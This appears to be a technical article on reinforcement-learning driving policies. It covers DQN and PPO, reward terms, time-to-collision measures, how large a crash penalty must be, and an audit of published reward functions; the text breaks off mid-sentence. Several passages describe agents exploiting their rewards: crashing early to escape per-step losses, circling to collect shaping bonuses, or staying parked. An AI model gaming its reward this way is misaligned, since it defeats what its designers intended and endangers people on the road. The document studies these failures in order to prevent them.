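# Reinforcement-learning driving policies: reward design, collision avoidance and traffic flow

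## How a car learns to drive from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get high scores more often. Researchers apply the method to car following, lane changing, merging from ramps and crossing intersections, mostly in simulators. The main alternative is imitation learning, in which the program copies recorded human driving. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that a program that optimises the long-run result of its own actions can in principle drive better than the people it would otherwise imitate. But somebody has to write the scoring formula, and the car will drive by it whether or not it captures what the designer wanted.

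### Driving as a sequence of decisions

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. At each time step, which lasts a fraction of a second, the policy (the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action) picks an action for the ego vehicle, the car under its control. The simulator then advances every vehicle by one step and returns a new state and a reward.

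On a highway, the state contains the ego vehicle's speed and lane and the positions and speeds of its neighbours. A common testbed is highway-env, an open-source simulator maintained by the Farama Foundation. EnvPool, a library that runs simulators in parallel, represents the highway-env state as a table with one row per vehicle and five columns: whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each direction. Ronecker and Zhu (2023), in *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, use positions and speeds relative to the ego vehicle and leave out its own position, so that the policy cannot learn to react to distance driven. A real car never has the full state, because its sensors have limited range and trucks hide other cars. The model is then partially observable, and the policy acts on an incomplete observation of the state.

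The actions can be very simple. The Farama Foundation lists five for highway-env: lane left, idle, lane right, faster and slower. Fixed low-level controllers turn each choice into steering and throttle.

The policy's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over a drive with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Ronecker and Zhu set it to 0.99 and have the car choose an action five times a second. At those settings, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 60% of its full value, and one a minute ahead for about 5%. A crash penalty of 100 a minute from now therefore counts about as much as a penalty of 5 now, so the choice of discount factor affects safety.

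The Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A car with an accurate Q-function can drive by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

### Deep Q-learning

Learning the Q-function rests on an identity called the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. Q-learning uses this as a correction rule. After each step it compares the old estimate with a target built from what just happened, and moves part of the way:

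$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $s'$ is the next state.

Suppose the car is close behind a slower truck, and its estimate for "faster" is 2. It accelerates and hits the truck. The reward is −10, and because the crash ends the episode, there are no future rewards to add and the target is also −10. The target is 12 below the estimate, so a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 1.2, to 0.8, which is still positive. A second identical crash lowers it to −0.28, and after ten it is about −5.8.

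The penalty must also affect the decisions that led to the crash. Suppose the car earned 0.4 for its speed one step earlier. If every action in the next state ends in a crash worth −10, the target for the earlier action is 0.4 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.5. If braking could still prevent the crash and has a value of 3, the target is 0.4 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.37, so the crash penalty does not lower it. In a predictable world, the penalty therefore affects decisions only as far back as the last moment at which the car could escape. A crash penalty alone gives the car no reason to keep a wider margin than that, except to the extent that other drivers are unpredictable.

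A table with an entry for every state and action would be far too large, and the car couldn't apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, and trained it on seven video games. The network takes the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass computes all the values the car has to compare. The training loop for a car, with the refinements that soon became standard, runs as follows.

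1. With a small probability the car takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. The simulator returns a reward and the next state. The program stores the whole experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory.
3. The program draws a random batch from the memory, typically 32 experiences.
4. For each one it computes a target: the reward alone if the episode ended there, otherwise the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. A second, slower-moving copy of the network, the target network, supplies that best value.
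5. It nudges the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between output and target.
6. From time to time it brings the target network up to date.

Consecutive moments of a drive are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would keep overfitting to whatever the car happened to be doing. Drawing experiences at random from a replay memory breaks up the sequence and lets each one serve many updates. Mnih and colleagues note that this method is limited because uniform draws give every experience the same importance and the memory discards the oldest first. This matters for driving because crashes make up a shrinking share of the memory as the car improves. They also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 to keep training stable across games, which would penalize a fatal collision no more than a slightly jerky lane change.

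The target network, a slowly updated copy of the main network, addresses a different instability. Without it, each update would also change the values the network is being trained to match, and the estimates could diverge. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) moved the copy a small fraction of the way toward the main network at each step. They found that learning without a target network was very poor in many of their simulated tasks.

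Random exploration lets the car discover actions that are better than it currently estimates. Ronecker and Zhu start with entirely random driving and reduce the share of random actions to 10% over 150,000 steps. At five decisions a second, the car still makes a random manoeuvre every two seconds on average, which is reason enough to train in a simulator.

Q-learning has two limits that affect safety. It takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to select those that are too high, so it overestimates values. This is dangerous in a car if the overestimated action is "faster". Double DQN, a common variant, reduces the bias by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with the other. A more basic limit is that the method maximises an average, in which a crash counts as just one more number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that plain DQN is not a safety algorithm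 and that in driving it needs additions such as constraints or a shield, a fixed check that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe.

### PPO and continuous control

A Q-network chooses an action by comparing its outputs, which works only if the list of actions is short. Steering angle and acceleration are continuous, so finding the best combination would require a search at every time step, which Lillicrap and colleagues judged too slow for large networks. Dividing each quantity into levels helps only a little. In their example, a robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. A car has only two controls, but 21 levels of each give 441 combinations, and the jumps between levels can make the ride jerky. Most DQN driving work therefore uses a short list of manoeuvres. Ronecker and Zhu's network, for instance, picks a target lane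 and a distance, and a conventional planner computes the trajectory.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoids the search by adjusting the policy itself. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) run the current policy for a while, then estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts the expected outcome. In the truck example, the critic predicted 2 and the crash brought −10, so the advantage is −12. Training then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable.

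Left unchecked, this produces destructively large updates. PPO therefore limits how far one round of training can profitably move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ the advantage. The quantity that training maximises is the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the policy accelerated towards the truck with probability 0.5, lowering that to 0.4 improves the score, and lowering it further in the same round gains nothing. If an update has pushed the probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full loss in place so that training can undo it. The program then collects fresh driving with the new policy and repeats. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues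 measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

For continuous control, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, say a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared, and the program samples a command from the curve. The curve's spread replaces DQN's random actions. According to Li and colleagues, PPO and soft actor-critic, a related method that reuses old experience, now dominate research on learned motion planning. They also report that, with direct control, small errors in what the car observes can produce large swings in steering. Some systems therefore let the policy choose a short trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows.

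### What goes into a driving reward

Most designers define the reward as a weighted sum of several terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts these terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Lane changes fall under more than one of these categories, so they have their own entry here.

- Collision. The simplest version is a fixed negative number, the collision penalty, whenever the car hits something. It scores a scrape in a car park and a fast impact with a pedestrian alike, so some designers scale it with the square of the speed or by what the car hit.
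- Speed or progress. Designers reward current speed, distance covered or arrival, or charge a small fee for every step that passes. Rewarding movement as such has a loophole, because a car going the wrong way still collects. Distance along the planned route closes it.
- Comfort. Hard acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) cost points. Some formulas penalise hard braking too, which can work against the collision term in an emergency.
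- Lane changes. A small cost discourages weaving, while some designers pay a bonus for overtaking. In highway-env the default for a lane change is 0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* page, and the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page gives a bonus of 0.1 for driving on the right.
- Traffic rules. Typical terms cover lane keeping, speed limits, right of way and red lights. Abouelazm and colleagues found no formula that strictly enforced the speed limit. The usual penalty grows with the excess, so a car can in effect buy its way past the limit.

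Collision and speed are the commonest choices for safety and efficiency, as *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) found, and the same survey calls the balance between terms hard to set. The basic highway-env formula uses only those two:

$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b\cdot \text{collision}$$

The default weights are 0.4 for speed and 1 for a collision. The simulator then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Its documentation treats such rescaling as harmless, which is true of multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Adding a constant, however, is harmless only if all drives last equally long. When a crash ends the drive, a positive constant rewards the car for every extra second it survives, and a negative one encourages it to crash early to avoid further negative rewards. The documentation forbids negative rewards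 largely for this reason.

An alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from recordings of expert drivers. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) lists its drawbacks as the need for a lot of good data, limited generalisation and poor explainability. Rewards are still usually hand-written sums.

### Time headway and time to collision

Crashes are rare, so a penalty given only on impact gives the car little to learn from. Many designers add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour they think will help. For safety, this reward is usually based on one of two measures of closeness.

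Time headway is the number of seconds between the rear of the vehicle ahead passing a point and the front of the car behind passing it. At a steady speed, it equals the gap divided by the follower's speed. A common rule is that drivers should keep a gap in metres of at least half their speed in kilometres per hour, which Dikilitaş and Sayar (2026) calculate as 1.8 seconds in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*. They measure from front to front, which adds the length of the leading vehicle, so published headways are not always comparable.

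Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed. *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models* traces the idea to Hayward. Time to collision equals the bumper-to-bumper gap divided by the closing speed, and it is undefined when the car behind is not gaining. If a car is 45 metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second, the headway is 1.5 seconds and there is no time to collision. If the leader slows to 20 metres per second before the gap has changed, the time to collision is 4.5 seconds.

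Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision for rewards because a low value marks a situation that demands an immediate response, whereas a short headway may not. However, a reward with only a time-to-collision term does not penalise tailgating when the speeds match. Dikilitaş and Sayar, citing earlier work by Vogel, describe short headway as potential danger and low time to collision as a conflict already under way, which is a fair argument for using both. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* states explicitly that neither measure is a crash probability. A time to collision of two seconds can describe a gap of 2 metres closing at walking pace or one of 40 metres closing at 20 metres per second.

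Li and colleagues warn that reward shaping can leave a car permanently stuck behind a slow vehicle. If the reward combines a term for staying near the lane centre with safety terms, the car can earn reward steadily by following the slow vehicle, without taking any risk.

### Why collision avoidance and traffic flow conflict

A parked car hits nothing, so any reward that gets a car to its destination must encourage it to accept some risk. Following distance involves the same trade-off. At 30 metres per second, five-metre cars that keep a gap of 1.8 seconds fill a lane at about 1,830 vehicles an hour, and at 1.0 second the figure is about 3,090. The shorter gap moves two-thirds more traffic but leaves less time to react when somebody brakes. A car merging from a ramp is safer if it waits for a large gap, but it holds up everyone behind it. The weights in the reward determine how the car balances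 safety against traffic flow, and the necessary size of the collision penalty can be partly worked out mathematically. The two aims do not always conflict, since a crash blocks a lane and hard braking can send a wave of further braking back through the traffic.

### Other vehicles, and the evidence to come

What a policy learns depends on the drivers around it. Most studies train only one car, the ego vehicle, and treat the others as part of the environment, often controlling them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. In self-play, copies of the learning policy control the other road users, so the traffic changes as the policy does. Both approaches are usually intended for mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next in the simulation, so a car that drifts has to recover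 from its new position. An open-loop test only compares the policy's choices with a recording, so a policy can score well even if its small errors would have carried the car off the road.

The evidence on how such cars behave is of several kinds:

- Theory calculates, from the reward formula alone, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. It covers any car that truly maximises the formula, and trained networks do so only approximately.
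- Audits apply that arithmetic to formulas that researchers have published. They can catch a bad formula before anyone trains on it.
- Simulation experiments let a researcher change one reward term, hold the rest fixed and count crashes and speeds. They are the best source on cause and effect, as far as the simulated drivers resemble real ones.
- Benchmark tests run many policies through the same scenes from recorded traffic, which makes the comparison fair. The recorded vehicles may not react to the car.
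- Road trials bring in real sensors, tyres and people, over distances usually too short to say much about rare crashes.
- Crash records of driverless fleets cover enough driving to set injury rates against those of human drivers. They measure a whole system, in which a policy trained on rewards may be only one part.

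## What theory says about the size of a collision penalty

A driving reward is usually a weighted sum, so a collision penalty of 10 or 1,000 affects behaviour only through its size relative to the other rewards the car can receive. This relationship can be worked out from a single manoeuvre.

### From penalty to accepted risk

A car is behind a slow truck. A successful overtake earns 1, staying behind earns 0 and a crash costs $r$. If the overtake ends in a crash with probability $q$, its expected return is $(1-q) - qr$. A car that maximises expected return therefore overtakes whenever

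$$q < \frac{1}{1+r}$$

For $r = 10$ the limit is 9%, and for $r = 1{,}000$ it is 0.1%. Choosing a penalty therefore sets an acceptable crash risk per manoeuvre, whether or not the designer calculates it. Even 0.1% is high, because a car that made a thousand overtakes at just under that risk would have about a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

The limit also depends on the reward for staying behind the truck. If the truck is only slightly slow, staying behind might earn 0.9, so overtaking gains just 0.1. With $r = 10$, the limit drops to 0.1/11, or 0.9%. Under the same penalty, the car accepts a higher collision risk where waiting earns little reward, such as in a long queue at a merge.

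Published reward weights can make a trip worthwhile even at a high risk of collision. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, driving scores better on average than staying put and earning nothing until the risk of hitting a vehicle reaches 71%, or the risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist reaches about 63%. The trained car won't necessarily take risks anywhere near that high, because a car that could also arrive by driving carefully would gain much less from the risk, and safe reinforcement learning methods usually add a separate limit on danger. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, apply the same reasoning to whole trips and convert the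 acceptable risk into kilometres per crash.

### Discounting shrinks the penalty

The overtaking calculation assumes the crash happens immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a crash 20 seconds ahead is 200 steps away, and $0.99^{200}$ is about 0.134. A penalty of 1,000 therefore counts as about 134 in the car's current decision.

Discounting matters most when the benefit comes before the crash. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for getting past the truck in 5 seconds, and its higher speed could cause a crash 20 seconds from now, with a penalty of 10. Without discounting, the car accepts a crash risk of up to 10%. Discounting reduces the reward to 0.61 and the penalty to 1.34, which raises the limit to 45%.

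The length of a time step has the same kind of effect. With the same discount factor and Ronecker and Zhu's five decisions a second, a crash 20 seconds ahead keeps 37% of its weight. Two papers can therefore report the same penalty and discount factor even though their policies give quite different weight to future crashes.

Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because, for tasks with a definite end, they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the problem. That is a fair way to judge what a designer has asked for, but the network trains on the discounted sum, so the penalty for a delayed crash will influence its driving less than the undiscounted calculations suggest.

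### How large a penalty is enough

If the world is predictable, a modest penalty does the job. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from what they call irrecoverable states, in which no crash has happened yet but no action can prevent one. For a car this stretch lasts at most as long as it takes to stop. Say it lasts at most $H$ steps. A reckless car can collect the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, on each of those steps before it crashes. A safe car collects at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, for ever. If the car pays a cost $C$ at every step after a crash, safe actions always score higher when

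$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With step rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and a car that needs 4 seconds, or 40 steps, to stop, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.5 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 50 at impact. If the crash became unavoidable 20 seconds before impact, the single penalty would have to be about 650. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version. In a deterministic system where failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and any larger one works too. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the horizon that the discount factor sets.

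Because traffic is not deterministic, the penalty for a collision is weighted by the probability that an action leads to one. If an action leads to a crash once in a million times, only a millionth of the penalty counts against its gain. In a deterministic environment, the full penalty would count against any action that leads to a crash.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for the random case. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, whatever the other rewards, and they leave out discounting. The penalty then has to exceed

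$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest step rewards, $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and $C$ now stands for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The reasoning is that no policy can gain more than about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ by taking risks, and that a worse policy raises the crash probability by at least $C$. If drives last 250 steps, the highest and lowest step rewards differ by 1, and two driving styles differ in crash probability by 0.001, the formula gives a penalty of at least 250,000. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the designer wants the car to respect smaller differences in safety.

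That definition suits a designer who wants the lowest possible risk, however much reward the car gives up. Other designers would accept a small risk so that the car can make progress, and Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is a poor tool for this. In their example, one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward and leads to failure. The best policy within the allowed risk takes the risky action 10% of the time. With any penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the risky action, and with any penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, including always failing. In the overtaking example, if every gap carried a 5% risk, a penalty just below 19 would make the car take every gap, and one just above 19 would make it take none. Real gaps differ in risk, so the car's behaviour changes more gradually with the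 penalty, as it takes the safer gaps and leaves the rest. Still, the designer sets the penalty for each crash and doesn't directly control how many crashes the car has.

### Rare crashes and noisy returns

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) ask what penalty would hold accidents to a target probability $p$ per drive. A drive without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and a drive with one returns $-r$, so accidents add $-pr$ to the expected return. If that term is tiny, a learner may prefer a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes. They conclude that $r$ must be far larger than $1/p$, which means a penalty well above a billion for an accident probability of one in a billion.

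A penalty of that size makes returns extremely noisy. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Here the first part is about $pr^2$ and the second about $p^2r^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $p$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \approx p\,r^2$$

With $p$ at one in a billion and $r$ at ten billion, accidents lower the average return by 10, while the variance is 100 billion and the standard deviation is about 316,000. A learner would have to average about 100 billion drives to measure the average return to within about 1. Learning is harder still, because the learner must detect how the average shifts when the policy changes slightly. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, subtracting a baseline, which the critic supplies in PPO, doesn't solve the problem because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

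Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that if one drive in $1/p$ ends in an accident, a learner must sample about $1/p$ drives on average to encounter one. Their test case is a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and some have to cross over. Each drive takes about 250 steps at ten decisions a second. If one drive in a billion ends in an accident, the learner needs about 250 billion steps on average, or roughly 800 years of driving, to see an accident. That is a lot even for current simulators, which Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, describe as running billions of interactions in days. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore leave safety to hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

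A drive in the double merge covers about 400 metres, so a target of one accident in a billion drives allows one accident in 400 million kilometres. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the human rate at about one fatality per 100 million miles, or 160 million kilometres, so the target is reasonable for deaths. Ordinary collisions are much more common, and a designer who only wanted to match human drivers on those could use a far smaller penalty and would see far more examples of collisions.

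The bound also tightens as training goes on. Early in training, the policy crashes often and has many collisions to learn from. Each tenfold improvement in safety then means it must drive ten times as far before the next collision, so learning is hardest when the policy is nearly good enough.

A huge penalty also causes trouble early in training. Suppose the car crashes on 5% of its overtakes at that stage and $r$ is 1,000. Each attempt returns about −49 on average, so the car learns never to overtake and gets no more practice at it. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Larger penalties also lengthened training when Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a lava square.

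### What can soften the argument

The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns learners that estimate from sampled returns and get their only safety signal from crashes. Designers can relax either condition, but doing so always has drawbacks.

One option is to penalize the policy for danger before a crash happens. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a crash-only penalty scores a near miss exactly like a safe drive. A penalty that grows as time to collision falls gives the learner feedback on every close approach. If close approaches are a million times as common as crashes, the learner gets this feedback a million times as often as it gets a crash penalty. But adding this term to the reward can change which policy is best.

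A simulator can also present dangerous situations more often than real roads do. Liu and Feng analyse how this affects the estimate of the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network. They assume that only critical events carry information on average and that everything else contributes noise. If one sample in a million is critical, discarding the rest leaves the estimate's average unchanged and, under a further assumption about how the noise is spread, cuts its variance by a factor of at least a million. They add that the critical events must include near misses, because a learner trained only on crashes sees penalties for bad decisions but never rewards for good ones.

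Koprulu and colleagues chose training scenes by how much the policy could still learn from them, and reached a 99% success rate a billion steps sooner than with uniform sampling. That is good evidence that the method speeds up training, but a policy that fails one scene in a hundred is still far from failing only one in a billion. Oversampling can also bias the policy. In theory, the best action in a fully known state doesn't depend on how often training visits that state, but a real car can't observe whether the driver ahead is about to brake. If sudden braking is a hundred times too common in training, the policy will drive as though it were that common on the road. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) raises the related concern that training on deliberately dangerous scenes may bias a policy towards the worst case.

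The third option is to learn a value function. Q-learning does this with step-by-step corrections, a form of temporal-difference learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts with Monte Carlo methods that average whole returns. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares the two on rare events, giving a car crash as an example. Monte Carlo estimates often need about $1/p$ drives, in line with the bound above. In the setting the paper analyses, a chain of $n$ states, the relative variance of a Monte Carlo estimate can grow exponentially with $n$, while that of a temporal-difference estimate grows at most like $n^3$.

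This is because a rare event may consist of common steps. A gap of 40 metres rarely shrinks to zero, but gaps of 40 metres often shrink to 30, gaps of 30 sometimes shrink to 20, and so on. A learner that has seen each step many times can combine them to estimate the danger of the whole sequence, even if it has hardly ever seen the full sequence.

This only works if the crash has such steps. If a single jump leads straight from normal driving to a crash, say because a child runs out from behind a van, the learner's data must include that jump, and the $1/p$ problem returns. Cheng and Weare also assume a finite list of states, data that starts from all of them, and a fixed policy. A DQN meets none of these conditions, since a neural network approximates the values while the policy changes. Their result shows that the $1/p$ bound doesn't apply to every learner, but it gives no guarantee for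 a deep network in traffic.

A large collision penalty can also make the value function hard to approximate. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), the penalty for a crash is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed at impact. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, that is 36,500, while the penalty for standing still is 4 per step. The value function therefore drops sharply near a collision, and neural networks fit such sharp changes poorly. The paper's method instead learns two smoother functions, one for ordinary driving and one for collision risk, and adds them together afterwards.

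### When crashing early pays

A collision penalty can also fail because of the other rewards, since a car that loses reward at every step can lose less in total by crashing early. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a minimal example in which each move has a reward of −1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. With no extra penalty, the best policy heads straight for the unsafe state, because that gives a total reward of −1 instead of −2. The best policy heads for the goal once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

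Suppose a car in a traffic jam loses 1 per step for the next 20 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.99, the jam adds up to a loss of about 87, so the car would lose less by crashing if the crash penalty were 50. The discounted total of a loss of 1 per step can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, so a crash penalty above 100 removes the incentive. The reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) subtracts 0.1 per step to keep the car moving and 200 for a collision. At a discount factor of 0.99, the per-step penalty can add up to at most 10, so it gives no reason to crash. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which too large a penalty for leaving the lane tends to make the car stay still until the episode ends.

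Highway-env keeps every reward between 0 and 1 to avoid this, as Farama's *Rewards* page explains, but this also limits the size of the collision penalty. When no reward can fall below 0, the whole penalty for a crash is the future reward it cuts off, which at a discount factor of 0.99 never exceeds 100. Suppose careful driving earns 0.8 per step and fast driving earns 0.9. The two have equal value if fast driving ends in a crash about once every 790 steps, which at ten steps a second is every 79 seconds. A designer can lower this break-even crash rate by bringing the ordinary rewards closer together or by raising the discount factor. At 0.999, it falls to one crash in about 13 minutes, which is still hardly safe.

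### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Extra rewards for good habits can backfire in the same way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a toy example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If it also earns 3 for every step in the right direction, going round in circles scores higher than arriving, because each lap collects the bonus again. Klassen also cites a real case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

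Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is high for promising states and low for bad ones. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these terms are added up over a whole drive, with discounting, almost everything cancels. A bicycle that goes round in a circle, for example, loses on the far side whatever it gained on the near side. If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy from that start gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

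For tailgating, the potential could be −5 when the time headway is under one second and 0 otherwise. Moving too close then adds −4.95 to the reward, each further step at that distance adds +0.05, and dropping back adds +5. The discounted sum of these terms over the whole episode is exactly zero. If the car crashes while it is too close, the last step also adds +5. This cancels the earlier penalty, so a designer who leaves it out has in effect raised the crash penalty.

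The immediate −4.95 helps because the learner gets a signal as soon as it enters a worse state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different Q-values. Shaping of this kind can therefore speed up learning, but it can't make up for a crash penalty that is too small. The overtaking car with $r = 10$ will still accept a 9% risk once fully trained.

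Ordinary shaping terms can change which policy is best. A flat penalty for every step at short headway, for example, is never offset by a later reward, so it moves the best policy towards longer gaps. The designer may want that, but the penalty is then part of the objective and has to be weighed against speed and crashes. Ng and colleagues also showed that, in general, only the potential-based form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics relies on direct shaping, which lacks this guarantee. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, and none of the eight they examined closely discussed whether the added terms change which policy is best.

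## What audits of published reward functions found

Anyone can calculate by hand, without a simulator, how much crash risk the penalty in a published reward function makes worthwhile. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus a few from venues that specialise in driving. They then arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for a close reading and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

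The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault in the reward function, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
2. Wrong preference order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive gets the higher return.
3. Undesired risk tolerance: driving outscores parking at a crash risk that people would not accept.
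4. Loopholes: trained cars show a bad habit that the formula pays for.
5. Missing attributes: the formula omits something that matters, such as the passengers' experience.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome, as a collision penalty and a charge for repairs partly do.
7. Trial and error: the designer adjusted the formula until training went well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the time step.

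### The crash and the parked car

The check on preference order compares two drives that nobody would have trouble ranking. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. If $G$ is the return, a sound reward function has to satisfy

$$G(\text{crash}) < G(\text{parked})$$

Knox and colleagues could compute both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, since the tenth was for a simulation in which cars cannot collide. They added up the rewards without discounting, assumed good driving up to the crash, and used a route length of 1 kilometre where they could not estimate the real one. Seven of the nine reward functions failed. In the table, CARLA is an open-source simulator of town driving.

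| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving at a set target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
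| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The roundabout reward ranks a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. The car earns up to 5 points per step for its speed, and loses 0.1 per step and 10 in a collision. The simulator takes ten steps a second, so the moving car collects 625 points in the 12.5 seconds before it crashes, and the collision penalty reduces its total only slightly. The parked car loses 0.1 per step for the full 50 seconds and ends on −50. The collision penalty would have to exceed about 660 for the reward to rank the two correctly.

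The original CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck, which is equivalent to losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In the version with a separate motion planner, the penalty is 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. If the target speed stays at 60 km/h, a stationary car also loses about 10 points a second, so standing still for five seconds loses as many points as a collision.

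One of the seven failing rewards is for a racing game, where road safety is not a concern. Without it, six of eight fail. The assumed route length hardly affects the result, because all seven score the crash above the parked car on any route longer than about 60 metres.

### Kilometres per collision

The intersection and crowd rewards passed, so for them there is a crash risk at which driving and parking score equally, the indifference point. If $p$ is now the probability of arriving, it solves

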